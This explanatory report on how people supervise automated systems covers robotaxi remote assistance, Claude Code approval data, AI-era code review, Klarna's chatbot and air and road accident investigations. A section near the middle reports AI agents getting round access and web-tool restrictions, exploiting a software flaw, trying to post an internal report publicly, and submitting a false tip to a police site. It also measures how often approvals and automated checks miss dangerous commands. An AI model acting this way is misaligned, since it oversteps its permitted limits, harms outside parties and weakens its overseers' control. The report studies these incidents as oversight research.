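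After a trial ends, a clinic still has to notice when its own results drift. Too many alarms are easy to spot, and Kelly and colleagues noticed theirs within about two weeks. A shift that made the AI clear too many scans would be much harder to detect, especially if nobody read the scans it cleared. A clinic could ask radiologists to check a random sample of those scans, but in PRAIM, radiologists found only one cancer in about every 5,800 scans that the program classified as normal. Confirming even a doubling of that rate would require checking tens of thousands of scans.

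## Operating records of robotaxis that ask for help

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, meets its difficult cases in traffic, where waiting for an answer can do harm, whereas a radiologist can usually return to a difficult scan later in the day. Companies, city agencies and regulators keep records of what happens when robotaxis need help. These records weren't designed as research and have no control group, and the companies choose most of what they publish. But the records cover millions of miles of real work, including days with conditions that no experimenter could recreate.

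### How a car gets advice

In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people assist their driverless vehicles from a distance. The replies describe similar procedures. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when one of Aurora's driverless trucks would request help. Motional's reply sets out the steps for its cars:

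1. The software recognises an unusual situation, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up point, and brings the car to a safe stop.
2. It sends a request that describes the situation and proposes a plan. The person who receives it can see through the car's outside cameras and sensors.
3. The person approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.
4. The software checks the surroundings again and follows the advice only if it finds that it can do so safely.

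If this fails, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone out to it.

At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, the software also sends requests when it could proceed confidently, as an extra check. It keeps making driving decisions while it waits. An agent with the right certification takes the request from a shared pool, answers within seconds on average and then takes one from another car. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. Waymo's reply describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

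If no answer comes or the connection fails, the vehicle is supposed to reach a safe place by itself. Aurora's trucks might pull off the freeway, and Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find somewhere to pull over. With this fallback, a slow answer should delay the trip without making it less safe.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person operates the steering, brakes and accelerator, so connection delays matter much more than in remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. The senator's staff also collected the companies' own figures for one-way delays.

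| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 to US centres, 250 to centres abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed |

Markey's office concluded that each company was setting its own safety threshold. The criticism is fair, since no federal standard exists, but the delays matter less for advice than for driving. An agent needs seconds to look at the scene and reply, so an extra quarter of a second makes little difference. The greater danger is that the software follows advice that is wrong or out of date. All the companies said their software would reject unsafe advice, but in Austin a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent.

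As a last resort, Tesla's staff may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

### How often people help

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, roughly half of them in the Philippines. The fleet had 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent on duty, and drove over four million miles a week.

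These figures set only a loose upper limit on how often agents helped. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give at most 8,400 answers an hour, or about one every three miles.

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often people intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests would be a poor measure of its software. It said that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolved the "vast majority" before an agent answered.

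Both statements may be true, but they don't settle how much the cars depend on people. If requests per mile fell by half while the fleet drove four times as far, the agents would receive twice as many requests. The car also soon resolves some requests itself, while others leave it standing until somebody replies. The number that leave it standing would be the most useful figure, but Waymo did not give it.

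Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. The drop probably reflects real progress, since Motional had improved its cars' ability to change lanes and avoid obstacles. But Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, and the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

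### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reported that the outage began at 1:09 p.m., peaked two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

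Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases, though, the software sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the reply. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours of the outage. At about 3 p.m., it began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood at junctions waiting. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

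Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The two counts can also overlap, because a car that waited ten minutes at a dark signal and then crossed it would add one to each.

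*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation where the outage began. Stalled cars blocked public transport in seven incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

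Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls totaled two and a half hours, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Reports of stalled cars were most frequent between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension did not clear the streets quickly.

The city's count is probably too low, because its staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also cannot separate the cars' effect from the outage's, which would have caused traffic jams anyway. Waymo's logs could help, but its filing omits the location and duration of each stop, so a two-minute stop in a side street counts the same as a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company at first withheld even the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. SFCTA, the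 county's transport authority, reported that at a hearing in March Waymo still declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, considered this an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars. That seems right about the backlog, but the cars' fallback also worked badly, because stopping is safe only in a safe place. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that this affects how regulators should classify such a car. A car at level 4 of the industry's scale of driving automation has to reach a safe state without human help. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3.

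### Why staffing for average demand fails

In an invented example, 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. This makes 3,000 × 30 = 90,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 25 agents busy. If each car instead sends four requests an hour, the fleet needs 100 agents, and a backlog forms if it has fewer.

A company with 70 agents would look overstaffed on a normal day. If the cars ran into difficulties independently, agents would be handling about 25 requests at any moment and very rarely more than 40. If each car made four requests an hour, the 70 agents could not keep up. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue would eventually stop growing, but only when about 900 of the 3,000 cars were waiting. Each car would then wait more than six minutes for every 15 minutes of driving.

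A blackout in one city could be enough to cause this. If 750 cars in that city each sent 13 requests an hour while the other 2,250 still sent one, the fleet average would also be four. Cars in cities with working traffic lights would then have to wait too, if they shared the same agents.

Staffing for average demand therefore works only while exceptions are independent. A larger fleet makes independent requests more predictable, because random variation among cars averages out. It doesn't help when a single event causes the same problem for hundreds of cars at once.

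The order in which agents answer requests also matters. Smith suspects that companies have poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many, which could make delays keep growing. In San Francisco, some robotaxis were blocking others, and an agent who answers a blocked car can't get it moving until someone frees the car in front.

When many exceptions have one cause, however, one answer may resolve them all. Waymo, for example, can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their need to ask for help. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights without power. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars at dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

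The cost rule supports letting the cars decide more for themselves in these conditions. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. When an agent is free, a check takes a few seconds and is worthwhile even if it rarely prevents a mistake. During a backlog, a car waiting for a check blocks the road for minutes, so it should decide cases that it would normally hand over. The drawback is that nobody corrects the software if it misjudges a dark junction. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the software can handle these junctions, but an agent had confirmed some of those crossings.

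The remedy is also specific to power cuts, and a flood or an earthquake would raise different questions. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars stalled again in heavy traffic around the Fourth of July celebrations, perhaps for other reasons. The mayor then called for state rules on how driverless cars operate during major events and emergencies.

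### Cars that did not ask

At the dark signals, the software at least detected that it might need help, but in the spring of 2026 some Waymo cars drove into closed freeway construction zones as if the road were open. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists one such event in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each, the car failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. The Washington Times (2026) adds that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones on 18 May.

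These were missed exceptions, and they too came in clusters, with 12 of the 13 happening on two days. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake until somebody intervenes, whereas a confusing closure may mislead only a few human drivers because they differ from one another.

In June, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 cars. The recall report gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. More agents would not have helped in the first case, because nothing prompts a car to request help with a closure it has not recognised.

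A recall in May concerned a different fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to drive through. In Ashby's terms, the regulator, here the car, detected the disturbance but responded wrongly. Engineers can correct a fault like this by changing the response, whereas a car that misses a closure must first be made to recognise it.

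Waymo began to update the software on 16 June, but the problem returned. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, in which a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on another freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite the company's corrective action. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

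The freeway ban narrows the operational design domain. It keeps the cars out of freeway construction zones whether or not the software can recognise them, but it also prevents all ordinary freeway trips.

When a robotaxi fails to recognize an exception, it doesn't ask for help, so the company's log contains no request. Requests per mile may therefore fall because the cars are handling more situations correctly or because they are failing to notice some that they should ask about. Crash records help to distinguish these explanations. Waymo reported that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. If that comparison is sound, missed exceptions have seldom led to serious injury. But those figures don't include cases where a car drives between traffic cones without hitting anyone or holds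 up an ambulance.

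## Operating records of software agents and customer service

Robotaxi companies declined to disclose how often people intervene, but Anthropic has published similar figures for software agents, which are AI systems that use tools to run programs, edit files or send messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) draws on two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first follows whole working sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by agents that Anthropic's customers built on its models. This sample covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions and had to judge each one separately.

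For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the conversations, so Claude sorted them by complexity, the reason for each stop and whether a person was involved. The researchers checked these classifications against internal data where they could, but most of the figures below depend on Claude's classification of its own work.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Interruptions by people also rose with complexity, but more slowly. The table gives the most common reasons, from 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from a person's instruction to the agent's next stop.

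| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
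| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At most of these stops, the agent asks for a preference, a fact or permission, then carries on. The person who answers is more like the warehouse manager who tells the program whether the goods arrived than the clerk who takes over an invoice. The number of stops is therefore a poor measure of how many tasks were beyond the agent's ability.

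Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode could affect the figures. The rise in questions with task complexity is fairly weak evidence that Claude stops at the right moments. If complex tasks take longer, an agent that asked questions at random moments would also ask more of them per task, and in the benchmark tests of hand-offs, random timing often did as well as more elaborate methods. The interruptions are some evidence that Claude misses moments when it should stop. In about a third of them, people volunteered context or corrections, at least some of which the agent should have asked about.

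### Less involvement in complex tasks

Anthropic found that people were less involved in the work of its customers' agents when tasks were harder, although the usual division of labour calls for them to be more involved. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

Anthropic offers two explanations. One is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. At ten seconds per approval, a supervisor would spend one minute approving a six-step task and an hour and 40 minutes approving a 600-step task. The other is that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence. Anthropic could not measure experience in this sample, so the second explanation is an extrapolation from Claude Code.

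The percentages are shares of calls, so a person involved in 87% of the calls in a ten-step task takes part in about nine, while a person involved in 67% of the calls in a 1,000-step task takes part in 670. People may therefore give complex tasks far more attention in total, and they may also review the finished work where Anthropic cannot see it. However, Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so both percentages are upper bounds.

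Light supervision of individual steps does less harm if mistakes can be undone. Only 0.8% of the calls, such as those sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Under the cost rule, it is reasonable to let the agent continue and to check its work later when the cost of error, e, is low. But 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls, and an average over all calls is a poor guide to the few agents that do risky work.

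### How supervision changes with experience

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in. Someone who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one. This is plausible, and would mean that automatic approval is not necessarily a sign of neglect. But an interruption does not prove that anyone was reading closely, since a person can see that an agent is stuck without looking at its code. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool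 enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

Manual approval turned out to be a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. That alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline much like those in the laboratory experiments on rare signals.

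An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, less than one percentage point more than the check alone. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the check the default on most plans. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but notes that the check still lets 11% of the dangerous commands through.

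People were much more critical when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, and rejected 39% of plans. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste. But a plan is a single decision with visible consequences, and people see it before the work begins. Supervisors with limited attention should probably focus on plans rather than on repeated requests to run commands.

### When the agent works around an obstacle

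Counts of questions and interruptions leave out the cases in which an agent should have stopped and nobody noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes some of these cases in four categories. In at least two, Claude worked around a restriction, either on access to data or on its own web tool, instead of stopping. The others involved exploiting a software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

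These failures differ from a robotaxi's failure to recognise a closed road, because an agent that finds a way around a restriction has evidently detected an obstacle. Its mistake is to treat a limit on what it may do as a technical problem. The distinction is hard to build in because getting past obstacles is also what makes an agent useful. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, when a different internal drive would have been a sensible solution. The automated check blocked the attempt.

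Instructions given in advance can also leave gaps. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it used a Philadelphia police site to submit a tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to recall someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

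The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. A rule to ask before submitting any form would have caught the tip, but it would also have produced many needless questions about forms such as search boxes. The company's examples do not include a rate, so they are not enough to judge whether the rule would be worth the extra questions.

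### Code review after output doubled

Someone can check what an agent produces even if nobody watches it work. Software developers usually submit each change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this review process at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company's records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

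In the main sample of 564 developers, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, relative to coworkers in the same month, and linked an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. The rest of the rise came in early 2026, for all developers at once, and could reflect better models or something unrelated.

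The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The average load per reviewer therefore roughly doubled, and the reviews also changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
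| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These percentages are shares of a growing total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more substantive work, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

This did not obviously reduce quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop, but say such measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A reversal also requires somebody to notice the fault, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code.

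Under the cost rule, scarce reviewers should get the changes on which a person improves most on the automated review. At this company, however, the share of human review fell because the volume of changes outgrew the reviewers. Towards the end, the company began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval, and He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so its doubling of output is unlikely to be typical.

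Other evidence is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and this share held steady over the period. They typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for much of it.

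Automated code review does not seem to have relieved reviewers much either. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said it improved quality and speed, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and teams with the worst backlogs may have been the first to adopt automated review.

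### Customer service at Klarna

Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run code and see whether it works. A company cannot test an answer to a customer this way, but the customer can often tell that it is wrong and ask for a person. If asking for a person is easy, customer service therefore has a way to detect exceptions that the accounts office lacks.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began using an AI assistant for customer service chats in early 2024. The company said in its launch announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers solved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that customers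 were as satisfied as they were with human agents.

All these figures come from the company, and the comparisons probably overstate the assistant's advantage if it took the easier chats. Suppose people used to spend 5 minutes on each of the easiest two thirds of chats and 23 minutes on each of the rest, for an average of 11. If the assistant took over the easiest two thirds, its two minutes should be compared with 5, not 11. The human agents' average would rise from 11 minutes to 23 even though they worked as fast as before. The satisfaction scores have the same weakness, because customers with simple questions are easier to please.

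The claim about 700 agents also suggests that the chats were easy. If each agent worked 160 hours a month, 700 agents would have about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Either the agents would have to handle several chats at once, or the chats needed much less than 11 minutes of a person's time.

In May 2025, Klarna began to bring people back to customer service by hiring freelance agents, though a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first". Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). According to Customer Experience Dive, a pilot recruited students, professionals and entrepreneurs, partly to replace the thousands of workers Klarna employed through outside contractors.

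Klarna's chatbot was still handling two thirds of inquiries when the company made its often-cited reversal on replacing staff with AI. Klarna was changing who handled the remaining third, and treating the quality of that work as worth paying for. Customer Experience Dive also reports an 82% improvement in response times and a 25% drop in repeat issues, but these may not be new measurements. A drop from 11 minutes to two is also 82%, and the 25% figure is from the launch.

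The share of cases a chatbot handles doesn't measure how well it hands over the rest. A customer who gives up in frustration can count as handled, and one who reaches a person may have to explain the whole problem again. To judge the hand-offs, an outsider would need to know how many customers asked for a person, how long they waited and how many had their problem solved at the first attempt. Siemiatkowski's admission that quality had fallen is more informative than the launch figures in one respect, because a chief executive who had promoted the assistant had little to gain from admitting this.

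## Investigations of failed hand-offs

Accident investigators reconstruct a single event, often second by second, from flight recorders, video and software logs. These reconstructions provide the detail about individual cases that Klarna's figures on millions of chats lack, and they are the best available evidence on how hand-offs fail. They can't show how often hand-offs fail, because nobody opens an investigation when a pilot takes over from the autopilot and flies on safely.

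Over the Atlantic in 2009, an autopilot handed control of an airliner to a crew who were not ready for it. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, neither a test car nor the person watching it recognised a pedestrian in time. In Austin, Texas, in 2026, a person gave the wrong answer to a reasonable query from a robotaxi.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, probably iced up. Their readings began to disagree, so the autopilot disconnected. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, describes the sequence.

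| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2:00 | The captain leaves to rest, and two copilots take over |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects; one copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the copilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns; within seconds the warning stops |
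| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. An A330's computers normally prevent a stall, but without reliable speed data they had switched to a mode that lacks this protection. The copilot's inputs took the aircraft from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, and it lost speed as it climbed. All three speed displays were working again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the aircraft was stalling.

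The autopilot had done what its designers intended, but it gave the crew little information. Several onboard systems had identified the speed problem, yet the cockpit messages listed only its effects, such as the loss of automatic thrust. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and then reappeared, at one point indicating a climb while the stall warning sounded.

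The stall warning was misleading. The computers discarded the readings that triggered it when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was very deep. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Neither copilot mentioned the warning aloud.

The BEA found that the copilots had no high-altitude training in flying the aircraft by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised the procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the stream of messages they now faced. As Bainbridge had predicted, they also had to take over without a clear picture of the situation. The continuous stall warning began only 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

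Airbus and Air France already knew that this model of probe could ice up. Air France had fitted a newer model to the first of its aircraft on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off, and finished replacing the old probes by 11 June. It also added simulator sessions on high-altitude flight without the usual protections and on approaching a stall. Europe's regulator told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had been consistent for 30 seconds. The BEA's recommendations included training pilots to deal with surprise, studying a dedicated warning for this kind of fault and reviewing how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

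### Thirteen crews who kept control

The investigators also studied hand-offs that had gone well, on 13 other flights where an A330 or the similar A340 lost its speed readings or showed faulty ones while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all 13, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits until the crew could use the autopilot again.

The prolonged pull on the controls set flight 447 apart from the 13 other flights, and it explains the crash better than the copilots' failure to follow the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The BEA found no sign that any of the other crews had followed the procedure either, and four of them had not identified the problem correctly. They survived by holding a normal cruising attitude or descending a little. In a simulation of the first 50 seconds or so without the copilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left but its altitude hardly changed.

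The 13 flights can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the BEA chose only events for which it had crew reports. That excludes any flight that killed its crew. It also excludes a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, on which both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the control would go, and then pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded. The aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude, but the pilots' first reaction was much like the one on flight 447.

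### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, on its second lap of a test route, with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

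The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was doing 45 mph, fast enough to cover about 110 metres in that time. According to Fortune (2019), the system first classified her as a vehicle and then reclassified her several times. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It tracked her until the impact without correctly predicting her path, and recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds beforehand, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

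By that time, avoiding her would have required more braking than the system's specifications allowed. Uber had also designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only soften the impact, and relied on the operator instead. The operator looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

So the operator had to guard against the emergencies that the machine recognised too late, and could do so only by spotting them first. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because of distraction by a personal phone. But in an interview soon after the crash, the operator had told the NTSB that they were watching the driving system's display and using neither phone.

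The investigators regarded the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation, and found that Uber had not properly recognised this risk or taken effective steps against it. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Other contributing factors were weak state oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs.

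Uber later made the Volvo's safety systems available while its own system was driving. It told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging, but Uber produced the result itself, on a case its engineers already knew. The board also asked the regulator NHTSA to set requirements for companies that test such systems. NHTSA (2020) replied in March of that year, and Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists its response among several that the board rated unacceptable.

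### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. These details come from a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and may change as the investigation continues.

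An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind followed it. Nobody was hurt.

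The NTSB has not yet said why the agent answered "No" or what the probable cause was. The agent may have had a poor view, misread the question or taken a cue from the passing traffic. But the way the car used the answer may also have been part of the problem. A wrong "No" could have led to a child's death, whereas a wrong "Yes" would have caused only a short delay. Suppose the software was 90% sure that the bus was loading, and that agents answer 2% of such questions wrongly. After a "No", the odds that the bus is loading are 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16%. That risk is far too high for the car to proceed, even though the agent is right 98% of the time. With numbers like these, the car should wait for a second opinion or for the bus to leave.

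Austin's school district had reported several other incidents since the start of the school year, and NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October 2025. On 10 December, Waymo notified the regulator of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars. The car on East Oltorf Street passed the bus a month later, and another incident followed on 14 January. In November 2026, *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* (Chen, 2026) reported a new federal query into whether the recall had worked. The East Oltorf Street incident alone cannot show whether it did, because the car stopped at first. Better recognition of buses would not correct an agent's wrong answer, although an update could change how the car responds to it.

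Koopman writes that the district had asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. Such a pause would have narrowed the operational design domain, as California's freeway ban later did, and Waymo would have lost a few hours of service each school day.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, so people break this rule too. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's record with school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The counts behind any such estimate depend on how violations are detected. Many of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas those from Atlanta depend on a bystander noticing. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many times an agent correctly told a car to stay put.

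### Who takes the blame

Both the BEA and the NTSB investigate to prevent accidents and leave questions of guilt to the public and the courts. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the public and the courts tend to blame the person closest to the failure. The title compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame for the failure of a machine they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

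Elish, an anthropologist, traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take over. If the aircraft crashes even then, the pilot is the only component left that can have malfunctioned. After the BEA published its findings on flight 447, American headlines concentrated on the crew, and one typical story did not mention the known trouble with the probes until its second half. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

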